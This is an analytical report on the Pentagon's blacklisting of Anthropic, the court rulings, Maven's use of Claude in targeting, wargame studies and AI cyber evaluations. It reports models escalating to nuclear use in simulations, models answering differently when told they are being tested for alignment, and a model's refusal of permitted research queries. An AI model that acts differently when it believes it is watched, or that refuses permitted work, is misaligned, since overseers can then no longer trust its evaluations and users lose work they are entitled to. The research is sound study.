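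The formal findings came afterwards, in a determination that Hegseth signed on 3 March. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo from Michael dated the day before. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He complained that the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that Anthropic had claimed a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander could hardly work that way, so if Michael's account is right, the department had a good reason to look for another supplier.

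Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a military use of Claude that its contract clearly allowed. The evidence was one unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day. An official who seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably not have been so close to signing a contract with the company.

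### Two laws and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lists similar acts, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that it refers to a person rather than an adversary, and includes those who may "otherwise manipulate" the software. Unlike "adversary" and "subvert", which imply hostility, "manipulate" can also describe a supplier changing its own product for reasons it thinks good.

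Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on 9 March, because only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under FASCSA, as Michael noted in an onstage interview reported by Vincent. On 26 March Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's directives, but left the department free to move to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the department's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could therefore keep removing Claude throughout the litigation.

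| Question | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law under review | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | The department could reasonably think so |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it had no notice beforehand | Yes, it could contest the decision afterwards |

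Lin's ruling depends heavily on what the government conceded. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can replace it only with a new one, which the department tests before approving. The government still feared that a future model might contain a hidden flaw. Testing can miss such a flaw, but the same is true for models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. That left only the department's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin found came largely from the company's public criticism. She also noted that officials kept discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's Mythos model after calling the company an unacceptable risk.

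### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

The appeals court ruled 2-1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support" for concluding that the continued use of Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the two judges asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

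The majority's main concern was reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority had little evidence for this concern. According to Steptoe, it relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would violate its terms. The agency seems to have been the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record showed the agency was dissatisfied.

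The reliability argument also does not fit Anthropic's two exceptions well. A contract term cannot shut down a model, though refusals and filters can stop it from doing a task. Yet OpenAI says the department let it run its own classifiers. If unexpected refusals were the main danger, OpenAI's safeguards should have worried the department at least as much as Anthropic's contract. The judges may have cared more about trust in the supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for the label.

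The majority held that FASCSA does not require malicious intent. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its models and can offer updates, so this reading could extend the law to any lab. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

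Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as § 3252, which would have made the designation unlawful. Anthropic had similarly argued that FASCSA's phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should mean something equally hostile. The majority replied that Congress had used different words in the two laws. Both readings are plausible, but Henderson's fits the purpose of a supply-chain security law better, since a buyer can deal with an unreliable but honest supplier by ordinary means.

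The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to explain by statutory wording. Lin ruled that the government had to prove it would have done the same without Anthropic's public statements, and that it had not proved this. The appeals court saw "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that in April the same judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the decision. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which included insults about "virtue-signaling" and "Leftwing nut jobs". But both courts read Michael's memo, which cites the refused terms and the hostile press as reasons. When an official gives both a lawful and an unlawful reason, the result depends on who has to prove which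 one mattered, and Lin put that burden on the government.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

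A week later, 17 former senior national security officials filed a brief in support, MeriTalk reported. They had served in administrations of both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that the department had skipped steps a real risk assessment needs, such as identifying a specific threat and considering alternatives, before Hegseth announced the result. They wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". They also warned that the government could lose access to advanced AI, and pointed to the Pentagon's interest in Mythos. Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians also backed the petition.

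On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse Anthropic's petition for rehearing. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, it argued that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. That argument is difficult to reconcile with the conflict between the two courts. Two days later the petition was still undecided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer are more cautious, saying that such petitions are generally unlikely to succeed but that this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court.

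The California case may also continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

### Moving the work off Claude

Hegseth's six-month deadline passed in late August. A separate memo from the department's chief information officer, which Lin dates to 5 March and Bot Mutiny to 6 March, had ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. The department missed both deadlines. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and on 5 October a department official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson confirmed this to the trade publication MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). If the statement is accurate, the removal took a little over seven months.

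Accounts of the move conflict. Michael said in September that all the work in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago". But according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department had still been using it in the last week of September, for analysis and in operations against Iran. Perhaps Michael meant only the main Maven contract, and some users kept older tools that connected to it. The BBC's sources were anonymous, but the department made its October statement only after the BBC asked about their claims, which suggests that the sources had some knowledge of the matter.

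Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play". An integrator can switch the model behind its software, but analysts may have built prompts and working habits around the old one, and someone has to check that the new one works as well. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he was defending his own decision and cited no tests. A former senior official told the BBC that people inside the department were concerned about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

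The department has apparently not published a figure for the cost, some of which fell on contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Anthropic's technology. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

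Anthropic's two exceptions presumably remained in its existing terms until the department stopped using Claude, even during the war with Iran. They do not apply to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

### Does the case deter other labs?

On one reading, the case gives every lab a reason to give up its limits. The former officials argue that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the designation, which the company estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

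The damage so far seems smaller than Anthropic feared. Harris and Cho report that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the ban. Lin gave little weight to the later revenue figures because her injunction was protecting the company by then. A smaller lab that sold mainly to government contractors might not have survived long enough to get an injunction.

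Much of the loosening of rival labs' limits came before Anthropic was punished in February 2026, so the punishment cannot explain those earlier changes. OpenAI dropped its ban on military work in 2024, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. Hegseth also told Amodei before the designation that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI gained limits after the designation, including the 2 March wording on commercially acquired data. Google's exclusions are not binding, and xAI has no known exclusions.

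OpenAI's surveillance clause is close to what Anthropic had asked for, so the department probably does not reject every such limit. OpenAI's weapons clause only restates existing law and policy, so Anthropic was asking for more on weapons. Amodei was harsher, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Rivals seem to have learned from the case that they can negotiate limits in private and in wording the department will accept. No other lab is known to have publicly insisted on a limit that the department had rejected. Other labs may be afraid to do so, or they may simply not be interested in such limits.

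On the other reading, the department merely chose a supplier whose terms it could accept. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, takes this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the military needs certainty from suppliers its missions depend on. Lin herself accepted that the department may buy AI from any supplier it likes.

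The government did more than switch from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google. The department could have let the contract lapse, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. The law blog Notice & Comment observed that the department instead used a rarely invoked security law, bypassing ordinary procurement channels. Trump's order also applied to agencies with no military role, such as the housing finance regulator, and Hegseth tried to cut off Anthropic's dealings with private companies.

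Lin struck down Hegseth's boycott and blocked Trump's ban. The FASCSA designation still affects more than the department's own purchases, because contractors may have to report their use of Claude and stop using it in work for the department. Steptoe noted in October that the department had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply these requirements broadly.

The rehearing will therefore partly determine how much the case deters other labs. If the full court requires malice, the department could still refuse to buy from a lab whose limits it dislikes, but it would struggle to label an honest lab a security risk. If the September ruling stands, a lab that refuses a contract term could lose both its own contract and its place in other companies' defence work. That would matter less to Anthropic, which has many commercial customers, than to a start-up that makes most of its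 sales to defence contractors.

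## Has the work made armed forces better at intelligence, planning and targeting?

Defence officials say the US military used Maven, its main intelligence and targeting platform, to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Maven included Anthropic's Claude at the time. Language models have very probably let staff handle more information in less time. It is much less clear whether they have made the military more accurate or more likely to win, because the DoD has apparently never published a comparison of staff working with and without the models.

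### What a language model can do at each step

A language model processes and produces text, so it can help wherever staff read and write. For example, a headquarters might receive 500 reports overnight about an enemy air-defence brigade and have to decide by evening what to do about it.

A model can *summarise* the 500 reports in minutes, so one analyst can cover a subject that used to need a team. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, UA.News reports. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need an eight-hour shift to read that much. But a summary can contain an invented fact, which an analyst can check against its source. It can also leave out the one report that contradicts the others, which is harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to it.

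The analyst then has to *join the reports with other data*, such as satellite pictures, intercepted messages and drone video. Maven draws on these and more than 150 other feeds, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. With a language model added, the analyst can ask in plain English which of the brigade's launchers have moved since Tuesday, instead of searching each database separately. But the model may match the wrong records, or present a ten-year-old entry beside yesterday's photograph as if both were equally reliable.

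Planners next draft *courses of action*, which are alternative plans for their commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites work suggesting that language models can produce such drafts quickly. A commander could then compare more plans in the same time, but all of them may rest on the same false assumption, for example about the range of a missile. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes the models' poor reasoning skills and cites earlier research that recommends them only as aids to human operators. Its list of uses in military simulations came from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so it is better evidence of what people imagine doing with the models than of what armies do.

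The staff may also ask the model to *propose or rank targets*. It can apply the same criteria to hundreds of sites without fatigue, but mistakes can accumulate faster than people can review them. If 1% of the sites in a database are mislabelled, a staff that handles 50 targets a day will encounter one mislabelled site every two days on average. At 1,000 targets a day, it will encounter ten a day and have far less time to check each target. Reviewers may also trust a list because it looks thorough.

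In logistics, a model can read stock reports, answer questions about where spare parts are and draft orders. Its mistakes are easier to catch than in targeting, because somebody will notice if parts don't arrive, whereas people examining a destroyed building often can't tell whether it was the right target. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven was spreading to logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. He added that the Iran war had highlighted the need for a better view of the munitions inventory.

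### How many people use the tools

GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal, reached a million users in two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026). In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had 1.5 million AI users, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). By September, a top official was reporting more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The weekly figure is the most informative because a running total includes everyone who tried the portal once and never came back. It means that more than half of the roughly three million people with access used the portal that week.

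Some of them may have had little choice about using AI. One official told Vincent of an "edict" that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule was partly meant to make people learn the skill, which is reasonable, but usage under such a rule is weak evidence of whether the tool helps.

The uses that people describe are mostly clerical, such as generating reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked the GenAI.mil portal for memos, slides and award nominations, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier" and others worried about invented facts. Those comments date from when Gemini was the portal's main model, and later models may have done better. Officials told MeriTalk that GenAI.mil was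 already speeding up operations and decisions, but MeriTalk's article gives no measurements to support this.

Maven has fewer users, but its work is much closer to combat. It had over 20,000 users in mid-2025 (Republic World, *Maven Smart System Explained*) and now has more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, has made it an official, long-term military system and moved its oversight from the agency that handles satellite imagery to Stanley's office, according to a Reuters report relayed by Newsbeast (*Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*).

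Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. About 5,500 Marines had used it by the summer. UA.News reports that the corps has also replaced its manual procedure for submitting situation reports with a Maven application. This is better evidence than a user count because it shows that a routine task has changed, though it doesn't show how much the task has improved.

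### Maven before language models

Much of what people credit to AI in Maven is older than chatbots. The project began in 2017 with image recognition software, which learns from labelled pictures to mark vehicles or people in new ones. This software can find a truck that a tired analyst would miss, but it cannot summarise a report or draft a plan.

Maven has been part of lethal operations since well before the labs took military contracts. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm.

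Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm. The headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased. But the number of strikes that used the algorithms is still classified, so it's hard to tell whether the algorithms contributed to the increase or were merely introduced at the same time. These cases aren't evidence about language models, which were added to Maven later.

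The best-known claim about efficiency also comes from this period. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which it developed its use of Maven. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later studied the corps' experience. Republic World's version of the claim is that 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that targeting information that used to take 12 hours now arrives in under a minute. This compares an exercise with a real invasion. It also spans nearly two decades of progress in computers, sensors and networks, so only a small part of the saving, if any, could come from language models.

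The language model's main contribution was to make Maven easier to use. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that it let a far greater range of people use Maven by asking questions in ordinary language, a capability Claude supplied at the time. Maven had existed for years before Claude was added, and the department has since replaced Claude without replacing Maven, so NDTV goes too far in claiming that Maven "was built over" Claude.

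### Venezuela and Iran

The military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. TechSpot and News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post, mention this, but neither explains what the model did. It could have helped plan the raid or only summarised reports about Caracas.

The accounts of Iran are more detailed. Two anonymous sources in the Post's report, as retold by A News, said that Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes. One source said the combination had turned weeks of battlefield planning into near-real-time decisions.

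Officials claim less on the record. A spokesman for Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", as NDTV reports. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information and that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how the system had performed.

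None of these sources separates Claude's work from the rest of Maven's. A language model can't give the coordinates of an Iranian missile depot unless someone supplies the data, so Claude probably retrieved and ranked sites that other tools and people had already located. That would be useful, but it would be a smaller role than choosing the targets.

The claims about speed also differ. NDTV reports that Maven has cut the time from finding a target to striking it from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Republic World reports a drop from 12 hours to under a minute, and the Post's source spoke of weeks. All three could be true of different tasks, such as planning a campaign or processing one image, but nobody can combine or check them without knowing when each measurement starts and ends.

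Strike counts are firmer evidence, and they show that the pace fell after the first day. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within 96 hours, which leaves about 330 a day over the next three days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, Newsmax reports. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month, or about 430 a day. Planners had prepared the first day's target list in advance. If Maven could produce targets as fast as its admirers say, something else must have limited the pace afterwards, perhaps a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting.

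### What the Minab inquiry says about AI

On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed 123 children, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so its findings are known only through officials who spoke to Bloomberg and the Washington Post.

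By their account, the failure began with an outdated record kept by people. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Indian Express reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Maven then used the outdated listing. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

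The investigators also criticised how people used the software. Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to spot stale or inconsistent intelligence, Outlook India reports. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was faulty. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

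Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human decision is a weak safeguard if the person approving a target assumes the software has already checked it. Public accounts do not establish whether Claude had any part in recommending the school. The case therefore supports the concern about undue trust in AI-assisted targeting generally, but is much weaker evidence about language models in particular.

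### Experiments with models as military advisers

Published experiments give more exact numbers than the war reports do, but they test artificial tasks. The experiment closest to everyday military work is also the smallest. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes an assistant that searches tactical manuals and answers questions from the passages it finds. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions with each of three small open models. The average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, and the pilots found it fast enough compared with searching by hand. Its weakest point was the relevance of the passages it retrieved. A test this small can show that such a tool is promising, but not that it improves how anyone flies or fights.

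Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how models behave when they make the decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

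At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for use in the disputed territory, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those times the accident rule had made GPT-5.2's action more severe than the one it chose.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
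|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins in the table leave out the three games in which a model played against itself.

The effect of deadlines may matter more to military users than the headline figure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A buyer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne warns that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed to the change.

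The game's design also encouraged the players to escalate. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity "may not come again", and every game had to end with a winner. Payne did not run the same game with human players, so his results don't show whether officers would have been more restrained. He calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

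According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues had already found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their answers depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their exact results are mainly of historical interest.

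A newer experiment found that models respond strongly to being told that they are under test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model judged every scenario ten times without and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 judgments.

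With that sentence, willingness fell in all 20 models, and the average dropped from about 21 to about 7. The reasons behind the answers seemed to change too. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. Most of this shift came from the models giving less weight to success and domestic support, and their concern for civilians did not clearly increase.

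An average of 21 out of 100 indicates fairly low willingness to use force, whereas the models in Payne's games escalated almost every time. The tasks explain much of the difference, since the first experiment asks about starting a war from nothing and Payne's puts the model in the middle of a crisis it can lose. Both experiments suggest that a model's advice on using force depends heavily on the wording around the question. A staff officer who writes "we have until midnight" may get different advice from one who doesn't, without either knowing that the answers differ.

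Simulations can reveal a weakness like this and help a buyer decide what to test before deployment, but they can't show how often it causes harm in real use. A model in Maven summarises reports and ranks sites for officers who may ignore its output, and it may have different instructions from the public version and refuse different requests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds that ordinary AI benchmarks are poorly suited to military planning because planning problems seldom have a single correct answer. Chupilkin warns against treating the low willingness scores as proof that the models are safe for military use.

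### What a defence contract adds to a public product

Anyone can already get some military use out of a public chatbot. In September, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces. A defence contract is therefore worth its cost only if it adds enough to what public chatbots already offer.

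*Access to classified data* is probably the largest addition. A public chatbot can't read secret reports, so it is of little use for most intelligence work. But a government can get this access without a frontier lab. Dantas's assistant runs offline on open models, and a defence department could install a similar system on a secret network if it accepted weaker models and did the engineering itself.

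Further training on military data, called *tuning*, could teach a model the department's abbreviations, report formats and doctrine, and the 2025 contracts provided for it. No lab or agency seems to have published a comparison between a tuned military model and the public version, so the benefit of tuning is still uncertain. A newer public model may well outperform an older tuned one.

*Cleared engineers* can connect a model to databases, fix its errors and show staff how to use it. Indirect evidence suggests this matters a great deal. The official who told Vincent about working much faster with Claude at home said the problem was what GenAI.mil could not connect to, and did not criticise its models. According to ExecutiveGov, Stanley praised the portal that same week for offering "the full user experience" of frontier AI. The official's complaint is more specific, but it is one person's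 experience.

Earlier access to new models would help most if the military could use them before its adversaries had them. On GenAI.mil, the military has instead received models later than the public, as happened with ChatGPT. An authority to operate, the approval a system needs before use, can take up to 18 months, ExecutiveGov reports, and Stanley's department is reviewing the process to speed it up. If approval took the full 18 months, several newer models would already have overtaken the one the military received. Pre-release access, which is a separate arrangement, could give the government a real head start in cyber operations.

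### Why more output is not the same as better results

According to Smith, Michael said in May that the department was embedding AI in its systems to make troops faster, more precise and better at making decisions. He added that AI should make them as lethal as possible. The published figures on users, pages and targets cover speed and volume, but not precision or the quality of decisions.

The war with Iran shows that hitting many targets quickly does not ensure victory. O'Connor writes that the United States and Israel hit 13,000 targets in a month, but nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that ventured through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told him that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory".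 Feldstein thinks the targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not establish whether striking them achieves anything.

This is a fair criticism of the people who set the war's aims, but it doesn't show that the software failed. O'Connor's title says that AI "betrayed" the war, but according to former officials cited in his article, the systems largely did what they were built to do. The campaign might have gone worse without Maven, or hit more of the wrong buildings, but nobody can rerun the war without the software to find out.

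The department could test the language model's effect by giving two groups of planners the same exercise and the same version of Maven, with the model switched on for only one group. The scenario would include traps, such as a barracks that has since become a school or a report that contradicts all the others. The organisers could count how many traps each group caught, time their work, and have the plans graded by judges who didn't know which group had used the model. If the group with the model was faster and caught at least as many traps, this would be good evidence of a gain. If it was faster but caught fewer, the model would be producing the kind of error that the Minab investigators described.

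The department could also use records from real operations to track measures such as the share of targets later found to be misidentified, civilian deaths per strike and munitions used per target destroyed. It could compare these figures for units before and after they received the software. The Marine Corps could have made such a comparison until October 2026, because only selected units could use Maven before then, though those units probably differed from the rest in other ways. Outside researchers could not easily repeat the comparison, because the records of which strikes used which tools are mostly secret.

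## How does the work change cyber attack and defence?

Outsiders have measured AI models' abilities in cyber operations much better than their contribution to planning or targeting. Testers can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it and see whether it gets in. Models improved very quickly in these tests during 2026. It is less clear how much armed forces have gained, because agencies keep their hacking secret. It is also less clear whether attackers will gain more than defenders.

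### One flaw, two uses

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its designers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. A person who finds one can report it to the software's maker, who then writes a correction, called a *patch*. The finder can instead write an *exploit*, a program that uses the mistake to break in. Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in the same way, so a model that finds them for defenders can also find them for attackers. The NSA has reasons both to report vulnerabilities and to exploit them, because the foreign networks it spies on and the American ones it protects often run the same software.

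A patch protects only the machines that have installed it. The security company Palo Alto Networks puts the average time to install one at 55 days, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Attackers can also study a patch to learn where the mistake was. In Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future said that attackers took 24 hours on average to exploit a vulnerability in 2026, down from 72 the year before. If both figures are roughly right, attackers often have weeks to use a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed. Defenders do have one large advantage, which is that an installed patch stops every attacker from using the flaw, including those who would have found it later.

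### What the tests measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

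AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI also used a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. In December 2026 it published results from a much harder network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

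| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

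Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. On AISI's separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Two companies had reached about the same level, so the Pentagon may not have been without a leading cyber model for long after its break with Anthropic.

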